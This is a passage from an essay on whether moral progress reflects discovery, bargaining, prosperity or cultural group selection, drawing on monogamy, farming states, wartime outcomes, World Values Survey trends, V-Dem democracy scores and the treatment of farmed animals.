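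A realist could reply that moral truth is partly about cooperation, as Arvan's theory implies, or that self-interest kept most people from recognizing the rest of it. Both replies fit the historical record. But if people recognize moral truths mainly where those truths suit their group, convergence cannot show whether civilizations agreed on these norms because they were true or because they were useful.

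Teachings of concern for everyone are harder to explain as cooperation within a group. In China, Mozi taught in the fifth century BCE that people should care for other families and states as they do for their own. Early Buddhists taught goodwill toward all living beings, and the Stoics of Greece and Rome regarded all humans as citizens of one world. These teachings probably arose separately, and following them meant giving up advantages. They are the best ancient evidence that people who reflect on morality tend toward impartiality. Their usefulness may still partly explain them, since Mozi argued that impartial care would end wars and benefit everyone.

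Such teachings did not reliably win acceptance. The Confucian Mencius accused Mozi of denying that a father has special claims. Mozi's school largely disappeared after China's unification in 221 BCE, while Mencius's book later became required reading for Chinese officials.

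## Norms that spread with the groups that held them

A norm can spread because the groups that hold it do well, however good or bad the arguments for it are. Researchers call this cultural group selection. It requires groups with different norms and some link between a group's norms and its success. A group may conquer its neighbours and absorb the survivors, or outgrow them, or outsiders may copy it because it seems to be thriving. Which of these happens depends partly on what outsiders can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of fishing groups, which can copy the radio antennas on their neighbours' boats. These groups can't see their neighbours' bookkeeping, so a good bookkeeping system may spread only as groups without one fail.

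### How slowly conquest works

Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated in 1995 that a norm that helps the group would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by conquest. They used records of warfare among clans in New Guinea. Among the Mae Enga, 18 per cent of clans disappeared in each generation of 25 years, typically after losing a war, when their members scattered to relatives in other clans. Turchin, in *The New Guinea puzzle*, reports that the rates for different peoples ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* gives a rate of 10 per cent from the same research.

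A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose only clans without the norm disappear, and the surviving clans fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. If 10 per cent of the clans without the norm disappear in each generation, the norm takes about 1,040 years to spread from a tenth of clans to nine-tenths. At 16.7 per cent, it takes about 600 years. Real norms would spread more slowly, because clans also lose wars through bad luck.

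This is far too slow to explain the reforms of the last three centuries. British opinion turned against the slave trade within a few decades, without anyone conquering the parts of Britain that supported it. Turchin adds that even the New Guinea figures overstate how fast cultures replaced one another. Clans mostly fought others who spoke their own language, and the island still has more than 1,000 languages.

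Winning a war can change the law for millions of people within weeks, as the Taliban's victory did in 2021. But a single war is a poor test of a norm, because many other things affect who wins. For changes that took decades, cultural group selection has to work mainly through groups copying one another's norms.

### Monogamous marriage

About 85 per cent of the societies that anthropologists have described allow men to have several wives. Rich and powerful men benefit most from polygyny and usually have the most influence over the rules, yet most highly developed countries now forbid it. Henrich, Boyd and Richerson (2012) argue in *The puzzle of monogamous marriage* that monogamy spread because it reduced competition among men and so made groups more successful.

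Henrich and colleagues imagine a society of 20 men and 20 women. The 12 men of highest status each marry, the top five take a second wife, the top two a third, and the top man a fourth. This leaves eight men with no one to marry. Henrich and colleagues expect such men to turn to crime and other risky behaviour because they have little to lose. Rich men, meanwhile, use their wealth to get more wives instead of investing it or spending it on their children.

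Their best evidence is about individual men. One study followed boys from a Massachusetts reform school until they were 70 and found that they were 35 per cent less likely to commit a crime while married. In China, where the one-child policy led to a surplus of men, a rise of 0.01 in the ratio of men to women went with 3 per cent more property and violent crime. Provinces had introduced the policy at different times for reasons unrelated to crime, which makes it more likely that the surplus caused the increase.

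Evidence from nineteenth-century Mormons supports the claim about children. In the families of the richest men, an average of 5.5 children per wife survived to age 15. The average was 6.9 in the families of poor men, who had less than a tenth as much wealth. Henrich and colleagues also find that countries with more polygyny (the marriage of one man to several women) have more unmarried men, and that countries with more unmarried men have more crime. They warn that their measure of polygyny is crude.

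Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato (2025), in *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out*, dispute the link between polygyny and unmarried men. The example of 20 men and 20 women assumes equal numbers of brides and grooms. With 50 brides and 40 grooms, ten men can marry two women each and the other 30 can marry one each. This surplus of brides is common where the population is growing and men marry younger women, because each generation of brides is larger than the one before.

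Gaddy and colleagues then examined 74 censuses from 30 countries, taken between 1969 and 2016. Areas with more polygyny had significantly more unmarried men in their twenties in only six censuses, and significantly fewer in 34. In the American West in 1880, counties with Mormon polygyny also had fewer unmarried young men than other counties. Gaddy and colleagues suggest that communities with a lot of polygyny put more pressure on everyone to marry. They think their results undermine a key premise of the argument from group selection.

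These results are strong evidence about recent Africa and Asia, but weaker evidence about ancient Greece and Rome, where Henrich and colleagues trace the roots of modern monogamy. Ancient populations grew slowly, which limits how many men can have several wives before other men go without. In one of Gaddy and colleagues' examples, with no growth and no age gap between spouses, only 0.7 per cent of men can have an average of 2.5 wives before this happens. In another, with 2 per cent annual growth and a ten-year age gap, 12.1 per cent of 45-year-old men can. But Greek husbands were often at least ten years older than their wives, which would have eased any shortage of brides.

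Monogamy may have other causes. *Disease dynamics and costly punishment can foster socially imposed monogamy* (Bauch and McElreath, 2016) presents a computer model in which sexually transmitted infections persist once groups grow large. The infections reduce fertility most among people with several partners, so groups that punish polygyny grow faster. *Why monogamy?* proposes that women prefer to be a man's only wife unless some men are much richer than others. This proposal does not explain why polygyny is so rare among the rich in the United States today, where differences in wealth are enormous.

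Monogamy later spread mostly because governments imitated the West. Japan banned polygyny in 1880, India in 1955 and Nepal in 1963. A government that copies a successful country may also copy customs that had nothing to do with its success, so these laws are weak evidence that monogamy helps groups.

Even if Henrich and colleagues are right, group selection does not always favour monogamy. They think polygyny may help a society that lives by raiding, because it leaves many young men eager to fight for wives and wealth. Monogamy did not protect all women either. Greek and Roman men had one wife at a time, but they could use their slaves for sex.

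### Farmers and foragers

The spread of farming shows how group success can favour norms that most people now reject. Many foragers lived in small bands where no man could give orders to the others, though some, like the slave-owning Tlingit, had strong hierarchies. Cofnas describes how hierarchical, militaristic farming societies exterminated or absorbed the egalitarian bands they met. He sees modern liberalism as partly a return to forager equality.

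Farmers could displace foragers without living better lives. Their skeletons suggest that in many places they were shorter and less healthy than foragers. But farming fed more people on the same land, and farming women probably had children at shorter intervals. If the number of farmers grows by only 0.5 per cent a year while the number of foragers stays level, there will be twelve times as many farmers after 500 years. Ancient DNA suggests that the farmers who arrived in Britain in about 4000 BCE replaced most of the earlier population.

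Farming alone did not produce kings, since people in New Guinea took it up almost as early as people in the Middle East and never formed states. Turchin attributes this to mountains and forest, which kept wars there small, so that no people could drive out the others. On open plains, larger groups could conquer over long distances, and those with commanders and taxes had an advantage.

The rise of farming states was moral regress by the standard of equal standing, and that regress lasted for thousands of years. It may have been progress in safety, since rulers often suppressed feuds, though archaeologists disagree about how violent foragers were. This history is a problem for Sauer's argument that the moral circle tends to expand as societies grow. The first states brought many strangers under one ruler, but they ranked them and enslaved some.

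### Energy and values

The historian Ian Morris offers a general theory of such changes in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that the way people get energy limits how large and complex their societies can be, that this determines which values work best, and that "each age gets the thought it needs". Foragers own little and move often, so equality suits them, and they tolerate a fair amount of violence. Farming states depend on heavy labour, inherited land and obedience, so people come to approve of kings, landlords and the authority of husbands. Societies that burn coal and oil do better with educated workers who can move between jobs, so they favour democracy, equality between the sexes and peace, while accepting considerable differences in wealth.

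Morris published several critics' replies in the same book. The classicist Richard Seaford pointed to egalitarian values in farming societies such as democratic Athens. Morris treats trading cities like Athens as exceptions, which is reasonable for a theory about averages but makes the theory harder to test. Seaford also thought that Morris's emphasis on competition and efficiency reflected the ideology of modern capitalism. The historian Jonathan Spence objected that Morris's broad categories leave out what life was like.

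The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values people happen to hold from the values they ought to hold. A farmer who believes his wife should obey him thinks this is right, not merely that it suits an agricultural economy. If he came to accept Morris's explanation of his belief, he might lose his reason for holding it. Korsgaard's objection shows that Morris's theory cannot tell anyone which values to hold, though he may still be right about why values spread.

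Fossil fuels have also powered societies with very different values. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were industrial states, and Saudi Arabia became rich from oil under an absolute monarchy. Saudi rulers could fund the state by selling oil, much of it produced with foreign labor, so they depended less on their citizens' taxes and skills. This suggests that the source of energy matters less than whether rulers need a free and educated population.

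### When success tracks correctness

If morality largely consists of cooperation that benefits everyone, successful groups should tend to have better values. A norm against theft, for instance, makes a group's members safer and richer, and the group stronger. But a society can also gain strength by exploiting some of its members, so success doesn't always go with better values.

A poorer and more miserable society can support a larger army than a free one. Suppose, as an invented example, that each society has 100 people. In the free one, everyone produces 10 and consumes 8, which leaves 200 for soldiers and ships. In the other, ten overseers produce nothing and consume 8 each, while 90 forced workers produce 8 each and get only 4. The second society produces 720 instead of 1,000, but it has 280 left over.

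If the work instead requires skill and care, which overseers find hard to enforce, each forced worker might produce only 6. The slave society then has 100 to spare, and the free society is stronger. In this example, freedom is an advantage whenever forced workers produce less than about 7.1 each. Changing the kind of work reverses which society wins, even though the moral standard stays the same.

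Sauer's argument that people join and copy societies that treat them better does not apply to slaves, who cannot leave. A king who copies his neighbour may be looking for a better way to collect taxes. When norms spread by conquest, their spread depends even less on what the conquered want. The spread of a norm is therefore the strongest evidence that it is correct when the people it burdens can leave or refuse to cooperate.

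### Did liberal values win the wars?

Liberal democracies were on the winning side in both world wars and in the Cold War. If they won because of their values, the modern world's liberalism is less accidental than MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies won about three-quarters of their wars since 1816, well above the rate for dictatorships. They thought elected leaders chose wars more carefully, because voters punish defeat, and that soldiers from democracies showed more initiative. But Alexander Downes found in 2009 that the advantage largely disappeared when he counted draws and treated states that joined wars later as a separate group.

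The Second World War gives some support to the explanation based on values. Enrico Fermi left Italy after its racial laws threatened his Jewish wife, and Hans Bethe lost his post in Germany because of his Jewish ancestry. Both then helped the United States build the atomic bomb. German brutality also turned many people in occupied Ukraine against an army that some of them had welcomed.

However, most of the German soldiers who died in the war died fighting the Soviet Union, a dictatorship. Britain also drew on imperial subjects who could not vote in its elections, including some 2.5 million Indian soldiers. The scholar Azar Gat argued in 2007 that Germany and Japan lost mainly because they were too small. In his view, the democracies' decisive advantage was the size of the United States, which owed more to geography and history than to its form of government.

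The Cold War is a better case for liberal values, because the two sides competed for decades and the Soviet economy fell behind. But South Korea and Taiwan built fast-growing market economies under dictatorships, which suggests that economic freedom contributed more to the outcome than the right to vote did. The three conflicts are also not independent evidence, since the United States, Britain and France were on the same side in all of them. Liberal values probably helped, but the record does not show that they would have won without America's size.

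### Hanson's worry about weaker selection

Robin Hanson draws a pessimistic conclusion from the same theory. He uses "cultural drift" to mean that values change without enough selection to remove harmful changes, which is almost the opposite of default drift. In a 2024 talk, summarized in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he argued that competition between cultures matters more than change within them, just as competition between species matters more than evolution within one. In the last two centuries the number of separate cultures has fallen greatly, and famine and war now destroy fewer of them. If one of a thousand cultures adopts a disastrous norm, the others can replace it, but if a single world culture adopts one, there is no other culture to replace it.

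Hanson had already said in *Testing Moral Progress* that the values people adopt as they grow rich need not be adaptive. His main example of harmful drift is falling fertility. In a more recent interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he told Ivan that cultural evolution is humanity's superpower, "and we broke it".

One reply to Hanson is that selection between cultures may never have done as much as he supposes. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's doubt that norms often have a clear line of descent for selection to act on, since people learn from many others and from their own experience. If most useful customs came from this kind of learning, weaker competition between cultures would do less damage.

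People can also notice and correct a mistake much faster than conquest could. China's government ended the one-child policy after seeing how few children were being born. But births roughly halved between 2016 and 2023, so recognizing a harmful trend is not always enough to reverse it.

This selection continues today. The Amish, a Christian group in North America that limits contact with modern society, number about 400,000 and double roughly every 20 years. At that rate, there would be about 400 million of them in two centuries. Hanson expects such groups to grow in importance. Their growth answers the fear that humanity will dwindle away, but it doesn't support the hope that liberal values will last, since the Amish restrict schooling and give men authority over women.

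The word "harmful" is ambiguous, because a norm that reduces a culture's numbers or power is maladaptive but may still be good for the people who live by it. Women who choose to have fewer children may lead better lives by their own standards, even if their culture shrinks. Someone who cares about the survival of liberal values still has reason to worry, because a culture that disappears cannot pass on its values.

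In the post "Directed Culture Trials", Hanson warns that civilizations may keep falling and rising unless people find "new ways to drive adaptation besides mass death and fragmentation". Any deliberate trial of cultures would need a measure of success. If that measure were population or military strength, the kingdoms that displaced egalitarian foragers would have counted as successes.

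## Survey values and democracy since 1980

In many rich countries, people changed their minds about divorce, homosexuality and obedience within a few decades, far too quickly for conquest or population growth to be the cause. Most of them had grown up richer and safer than any earlier generation, and the prosperity explanation holds that this made them more tolerant. Researchers can test this explanation against surveys conducted since 1981. They can also test it against the political record since then, because many countries have become less democratic while most of the world grew richer.

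### Two theories of safety and tolerance

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart thought that people's values depend on how secure their survival seems. For most of history survival was precarious, and people relied on their own group, distrusted strangers and deferred to strong leaders. Inglehart (2018) argued in *Cultural Evolution* that economic growth after 1945 let many people take survival for granted and care more about self-expression. He believed people form their basic values when they are young, so a society's values should change slowly, as generations raised in safety replace those raised in hardship. His collaborator Christian Welzel calls the new values "emancipative". They include sexual freedom, equality between men and women, independence for children and a say in government.

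Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, focus more on the treatment of outsiders. They compare people to water fleas, some of which grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemicals from predators, because armour slows them down and uses energy. They argue that people who grow up with signs of danger from other groups likewise develop a morality that excludes outsiders. Without these signs, a more inclusive morality, which they call a "luxury good", becomes possible but not certain, since it also needs things like trade with strangers and better moral reasoning.

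Some of Buchanan and Powell's evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a stranger can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People from societies with developed markets treat strangers much more fairly. This fits the theory, but the bargaining explanation would predict it too, because trading partners are useful to one another. Buchanan and Powell also cite a link between infectious disease and hostility to outsiders. That evidence is weaker, given what Bromham and colleagues found about similar claims.

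The two theories differ most in what they predict when security falls. Under Inglehart's theory, a recession should lower tolerance slightly and briefly, and a lasting reversal requires a generation that grows up insecure. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, incomes and life expectancy fell sharply in Russia, and Russians put more weight on survival in surveys. But they had lost their political system and official ideology at the same time, so poverty may not have been the only cause.

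Buchanan and Powell expect inclusive values to erode even in a rich and safe country if enough people come to believe that outsiders threaten them. Politicians can create that belief. A Nazi manual told schoolteachers to teach the golden rule but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades", while other lessons presented Jews as dangerous and subhuman. Because the theory depends on perceived threat, it explains how a country can regress without becoming poorer, but it is also hard to refute unless someone measures how threatened people felt before their values changed.

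### What people told the interviewers

The World Values Survey has questioned representative samples in about a hundred countries, in waves several years apart. Interviewers ask people, for example, to rate on a ten-point scale how justifiable divorce, abortion or homosexuality is, and to say whether obedience is an important quality for a child to learn. The survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) summarizes the answers on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression.

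Welzel found that emancipative values rose in almost every country with data, fastest in knowledge-based economies and slowest in traditional ones. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on national cultures, describes how he also tested the order of events in 49 countries. Growing wealth and more emancipative values each predicted the other. The test was partly indirect, because he had to estimate some countries' earlier values by projecting later trends backwards. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* presents a rival theory that values had to change first, because economies could not develop until reason and humanism had displaced ethnocentrism and strict religious custom. If that is right, wealth is partly a result of liberal values and cannot fully explain them.

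How much of the change came from younger generations replacing older ones differs between issues and countries, but replacement cannot explain all of the change on the fastest-moving issues. In the US General Social Survey, support for same-sex marriage rose from 11 per cent in 1988 to 68 per cent in 2018. Nearly half of the adults in 2018 were already adults in 1988. If their support had stayed at 11 per cent and everyone else had been in favour, the total could hardly have passed 60 per cent. The sociologist Dawn Baunach analysed the same survey up to 2010 and found that most of the rise came from people changing their minds.

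This fits poorly with the claim that people keep the values of their youth. Inglehart later added that once a new norm becomes dominant, the wish to conform leads more people to adopt it, and opinion can then change much faster than generations replace one another. That is plausible, but if so, the later, faster part of the change is weak evidence about how security affects values.

### Growing differences between countries

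Differences in values between societies have grown so far, although they should eventually shrink if rising wealth moves all societies toward the same values. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put answers to the 40 values questions included in every survey wave on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and measured the spread of these averages using the standard deviation.

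The spread increased on 27 of the 40 questions, most of all on those about emancipative values. It rose by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality can be justified and by 42 per cent for the importance of obedience in children. The main reason was a widening gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

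A survey that adds more varied countries over time would show growing differences even if nobody changed their mind. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. These countries' values were still further apart in the later decades than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s, so the divergence had slowed or stopped.

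These results support Hanson's suspicion that values are changing without converging, at least for the last forty years, and they count against Huemer's picture of societies settling on one answer. But countries can also move apart for a while because some started changing earlier. Suppose acceptance of divorce in one country rises from 10 per cent to 45, then 86, then 98, at intervals of twenty years, and another country follows the same path twenty years later, starting from about 1 per cent. The gap between them grows from 9 points to 35 and then 41 before shrinking to 12, so someone who observed only the first forty years would see steady divergence.

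Hong Kong and Canada fit this pattern. Between about 2000 and 2020, the average rating for whether homosexuality can be justified rose from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong and from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, so the gap grew even though both moved in the same direction. Pakistan's growing emphasis on obedience does not fit, and neither do the averages for Africa and Asia, which hardly changed on the questions where countries diverged most. Because the data end in 2022, they cannot show whether those countries will follow later or are moving in a different direction.

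This study weakens the prosperity explanation but does not refute it. Countries with similar incomes have had the most similar values for forty years. But income per person roughly doubled in both Hong Kong and Canada over those two decades, and Canadians' views changed more. The link between similar values and geographical closeness also became about twice as strong. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that wealth may have led Western countries toward emancipative values because of their particular history, while some other countries used their new wealth and power to affirm their own traditions. They say more research is needed to settle whether wealth causes the change at all. If they are right about the West, prosperity explains only how fast values changed, and the single-wave explanation has to account for the direction.

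### Do better arguments win?

Researchers have rarely tested the discovery explanation quantitatively, because it seldom specifies which opinions should spread. The Swedish researcher Pontus Strimling and his colleagues have a theory that does specify this. They divide moral arguments into those about harm, fairness and liberty, which appeal to nearly everyone, and those about loyalty, authority and purity, which appeal mainly to conservatives. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if people can defend it better than its opposite with arguments about harm, fairness and liberty.

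A small advantage within one group is enough to move a whole society. Suppose there are 10,000 liberals and 10,000 conservatives, and half of each group holds the favoured opinion. Each year everyone hears one argument from a random person. An argument for the other side changes a person's mind 10 per cent of the time, but only 4 per cent of the time when the person is a liberal who holds the favoured opinion. In the first year, 250 liberals adopt the opinion and 100 give it up, while 250 conservatives switch each way. The favoured opinion is now slightly more common, so in the second year about 254 conservatives adopt it and only 246 give it up. Conservatives follow liberals after a delay, even though arguments for and against the opinion persuade them equally well.

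Strimling and colleagues first tested this on 44 years of American polls. Opinions better supported by arguments about harm and fairness were more popular among liberals and gained ground among both liberals and conservatives. The better supported an opinion was, the faster it gained ground, which would explain why views on gay rights changed so quickly. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues ran a worldwide test in *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025). They asked 965 Americans and Greeks which arguments could support each side of 33 moral issues, then compared the answers with changes in opinion in 94 societies since the 1980s.

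| Opinion | Countries | Argument advantage | Odds after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 92 | 0.57 | 1.90 |
| Divorce can be justified | 93 | 0.44 | 1.43 |
| Abortion can be justified | 93 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | 42 | −0.45 | 0.68 |
| Adultery can be justified | 37 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | 35 | −0.28 | 1.15 |
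| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 25 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The odds are the number of people who hold an opinion divided by the number who reject it, so 1.90 means this ratio nearly doubled in a decade. Across all 33 issues, the correlation between argument advantage and change was 0.63, so the advantage accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity correlated negatively with change (−0.65). Opinion also moved faster in societies where people rely more on harm and fairness. The pattern of change was similar across groups of countries, which is compatible with Jackson and Medvedev's divergence because countries can move in the same direction at very different speeds.

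An experiment supports the assumption about which arguments persuade whom. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 Americans short arguments on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while those about loyalty, authority and tradition persuaded only conservatives, according to *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, a summary from Strimling's institute, the Institute for Futures Studies.

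These results are good evidence that the direction of change was not random, and they make it more likely that moral argument contributed to it. They do not show that the winning opinions are true, because the same process would spread a false opinion if it had wider appeal. A realist can add that harm and fairness really matter morally, but polls cannot test that philosophical claim.

The prosperity explanation also predicts many of the same changes. If security makes people care more about individuals and less about authority, acceptance of divorce and homosexuality should rise whether or not anyone argues about them. Strimling and colleagues reply that no other theory has predicted how fast opinion moves on each issue, which counts in their favour. However, they collected their ratings of arguments only recently, so people may have learned to describe an opinion as fair because it was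 already gaining support. People may also use such arguments without being persuaded by them. *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which people often cited harm strategically when debating issues such as abortion and sex work.

The clearest failure concerns immigrants. Harm and fairness arguments strongly favour equal rights for legal immigrants, yet support fell in the 25 countries with data. Strimling and colleagues suggest that migration increased and raised economic worries that moral arguments do not capture. Buchanan and Powell's theory, in which people become less inclusive when they see newcomers as a threat, predicts this case better. The bargaining explanation does too, because most immigrants cannot vote. This is a single issue, but one of the few on the list where the people who would gain are outsiders.

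### Democracy for the average person

Huemer counted the spread of democracy as part of the evidence for moral truth. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries from 0 to 1 on free elections, civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the government. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues) counts 92 autocracies, home to 74 per cent of the world's people, and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The level of democracy for the average person is back to where it was in 1978.

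That comparison depends on weighting countries by population. The plain average score, which counts Timor-Leste as much as India, has fallen by 10 per cent since its peak in 2012, to about its 1995 level. The population-weighted score has fallen by 30 per cent since 2003. The weighted score better describes how people live, but the plain average is better for testing explanations, because a change of government in India is one political event even though it affects 1.4 billion people.

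The share of people living in autocracies rose from 50 per cent in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025. India, with nearly 18 per cent of the world's population, accounts for about three-quarters of that rise. India still holds contested elections, and in 2024 the ruling party lost its majority in parliament. If V-Dem placed India just above the line between autocracy and democracy, the share would be about 56 per cent.

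Such judgements come largely from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. V-Dem uses a statistical model to adjust for some experts being stricter than others, but the model cannot easily detect a mood that affects all of them at once. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that years of news about democratic decline may have made experts harsher. They looked at more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline. V-Dem researchers replied that they found no such change in how experts score. They also noted that a government can keep holding elections while censoring the press and harassing its opponents, as many have done.

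In *The global development of value orientations, political support and democracy since the 1990s*, the political scientist Hoffmann-Lange studies surveys from 89 countries and concludes that democracy has declined since the mid-2000s, but less dramatically than V-Dem describes. The evidence for some decline is strong, but the comparison with 1978 is much more sensitive to how V-Dem scores and weights a few very large countries.

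### Two bad decades in two centuries

A twenty-year decline in democracy does not rule out a trend toward it over centuries. Suppose, using invented numbers, that democracy gains ground in 70 per cent of decades if there is a drift toward it, and in 50 per cent if there is none. Someone who starts at even odds and sees gains in fourteen of twenty decades should give drift a probability of about 84 per cent. Two more decades, both with losses, lower this to about 65 per cent, so the decline is evidence against drift but does not cancel the earlier record. Because gains and losses come in waves, neighbouring decades are not independent. Both the long rise and the recent fall are therefore weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

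Democracy suffered a worse collapse between the world wars, then recovered and later spread far beyond its old peak. But that recovery began with the Allied victory in the Second World War, so it does not show that democracy recovers by itself. Buchanan and Powell think the recent trend toward inclusion is not inevitable, and perhaps not even probable.

Welzel is more confident, and in *Why the Future Is Democratic* he compares the recent decline to eddies in a larger current. In *Democratic Horizons*, Welzel (2021) finds that a country's cultural zone explains some 70 per cent of the variation between autocracy and democracy, and that this has changed little in 120 years. He thinks lasting regime changes happen when a government no longer fits its people's values. If so, more autocracies should come under pressure as emancipative values spread, and countries where these values are already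 strong should be fairly safe.

The United States is therefore an important test. Nord and colleagues report that it lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in more than fifty years, mainly because power became concentrated in the presidency. They also list Italy and the United Kingdom among the countries becoming less democratic. Welzel allows for short illiberal cycles, so a quick recovery in these countries would support him. A long decline would suggest that emancipative values protect democracy less than he thinks.

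### Did values fall too?

Democratic institutions seem to have declined more than tolerance has. In Europe and the Americas, acceptance of divorce and homosexuality kept rising in surveys that ran to 2022, well after the democratic decline had begun. This makes it hard to treat liberalization as a single process, because people can become more tolerant of how others live while their governments become less accountable.

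Support for democracy itself may have weakened more. Democracy Digest quotes figures showing that 52 per cent of people now favour a strong leader who need not bother with parliament or elections, up from 38 per cent in 2009. The World Values Survey covers different countries in each wave, which may account for some of the rise. Inglehart blamed growing inequality and immigration for an authoritarian backlash, which would explain why people could feel less secure as their countries got richer. But if security can fall while incomes rise, testing the prosperity explanation requires a measure of security that does not depend on how people voted.

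Weaker institutions may also slow later changes in values. Strimling told Nautilus that his process "can't work unless people are actually discussing it". V-Dem found that in 2005 freedom of expression was getting worse in 7 countries and better in 25. By 2025 it was getting worse in 44 and better in 11.

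## Farmed animals, a group that cannot bargain

A group that cannot speak can benefit from open debate only if other people take up its cause. Farmed animals are by far the largest such group. They cannot strike, vote, argue or revolt, so the bargaining explanation predicts that people will concede nothing to them. Any improvement must come from people who care about animals or who gain something else by protecting them. The discovery explanation predicts that protection will grow as people learn what animals feel, even where it costs money, and the prosperity explanation predicts that rich societies will treat animals better. But people can bargain on others' behalf, as British petitioners did for slaves, so a reform that follows a pressure campaign does not prove that the people who granted it cared about animals.

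### Laws and pledges

The British Parliament began by outlawing animal cruelty that its own members could easily give up. It passed its first law against cruelty to cattle, sheep and horses in 1822. Two years later Thomas Buxton and William Wilberforce, both leading opponents of slavery, helped to found the society that became the RSPCA. In 1835 Parliament banned bull-baiting and cockfighting, which by then had mostly working-class followings. But hunting foxes with hounds, a sport of landowners, stayed legal in England until 2005.

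Laws on modern farms came much later. The European Union banned bare battery cages for hens in 2012 but still allows "enriched" cages with a nest, litter and a perch. G4Food's *Eliminarea cuștilor pentru găini* gives the minimum usable space as 600 square centimetres per hen, slightly less than a sheet of A4 paper. About 135 million hens, or 34.5 per cent of the EU flock, lived in enriched cages in 2025, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*.

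About 1.4 million Europeans signed a petition against cages. The Brussels Times' *EU’s new Livestock Strategy prioritizes competitiveness amid animal welfare concerns* reports that the European Commission promised in 2021 to propose new animal welfare laws by the end of 2023 but missed the deadline. A draft that leaked in November 2026 would give existing farms twelve years to change, so some hens could remain in cages until 2040. The Commission may still alter the draft, and the European Parliament and member states would have to approve it. According to the draft, the reforms, which would also end the routine killing of male chicks, would raise egg prices by only about 0.53 per cent. If that is right, higher prices for shoppers do little to explain the delay. Producers, who have to pay for new buildings, have a stronger reason to lobby than any shopper does.

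In the United States, ten states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from them. Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* puts the cage-free share of American hens at about 48 per cent in May 2026, up from 6 per cent in 2015. These gains are not secure. When bird flu made eggs scarce in early 2025, Nevada suspended its cage-free law for 120 days. That July, the US Justice Department sued California, blaming its rules for higher egg prices.

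Much of the American change came from companies that pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review by a research group that supports animal advocates, describes a study of 44 countries over 13 years. Each new pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living outside cages, or 3.5 points per hundred pledges. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge found that many companies made their pledges right after campaigners targeted them, and that new pledges stopped when the campaigns did. Campaigners who cared about hens seem to have bargained on their behalf with companies, many of which probably cared about their reputations.

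Companies have kept the simpler promises far more often than the expensive ones. By February 2026 they had fulfilled 64 per cent of cage-free pledges with deadlines in 2025 or earlier, but only 6 per cent of those under the Better Chicken Commitment, which requires more space, humane slaughter and slower-growing breeds for chickens raised for meat. The cage-free figure may understate progress, because a company that has switched 95 per cent of its eggs still counts as having failed. Food Ingredients First's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push as Brussels targets protein security* cites another tracker, which puts the average company's transition to cage-free eggs at 79 per cent. Worldwide, only 16 per cent of laying hens live outside cages.

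### More animals, in worse conditions

Meanwhile, people have killed more animals almost every year. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, using data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, counts 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered in 2024. That is roughly ten times the number in 1961, while the human population has less than tripled. Fish are harder to count because governments record them by weight. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* estimates the number from typical weights for each species. Faunalytics' *Wild Fishes Are Caught By The Trillions Every Year* summarizes similar research that found a total wild catch of 22 to 44 trillion fish over twenty years.

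| Animals | Killed in a year | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals | 87.9 billion (2024) | About ten times the 1961 figure |
| Farmed fish | 86 to 180 billion (2022) | Rose nine-fold from 1990 to 2019 |
| Wild-caught fish | 1.1 to 2.2 trillion (average) | Catch by weight roughly flat |

Most farmed animals live in factory farms, which keep large numbers in crowded conditions, usually indoors. In *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (2019), Anthis and Anthis estimated that 74 per cent of farmed land animals and nearly all farmed fish live this way, but warned of substantial uncertainty. American data are better, and Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* reports an estimate that 99 per cent of US livestock were factory farmed in 2022.

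People eat more meat than they used to, and more of it comes from small animals. According to *From pork to poultry*, an article on the FAO's figures, the meat supply per person rose from about 25 kilograms a year in 1961 to 47 in 2022, and poultry rose from under 3 to about 17. One cow provides as much meat as more than a hundred chickens, so someone who switches from beef to chicken for her health or the climate greatly increases the number of animals killed for her.

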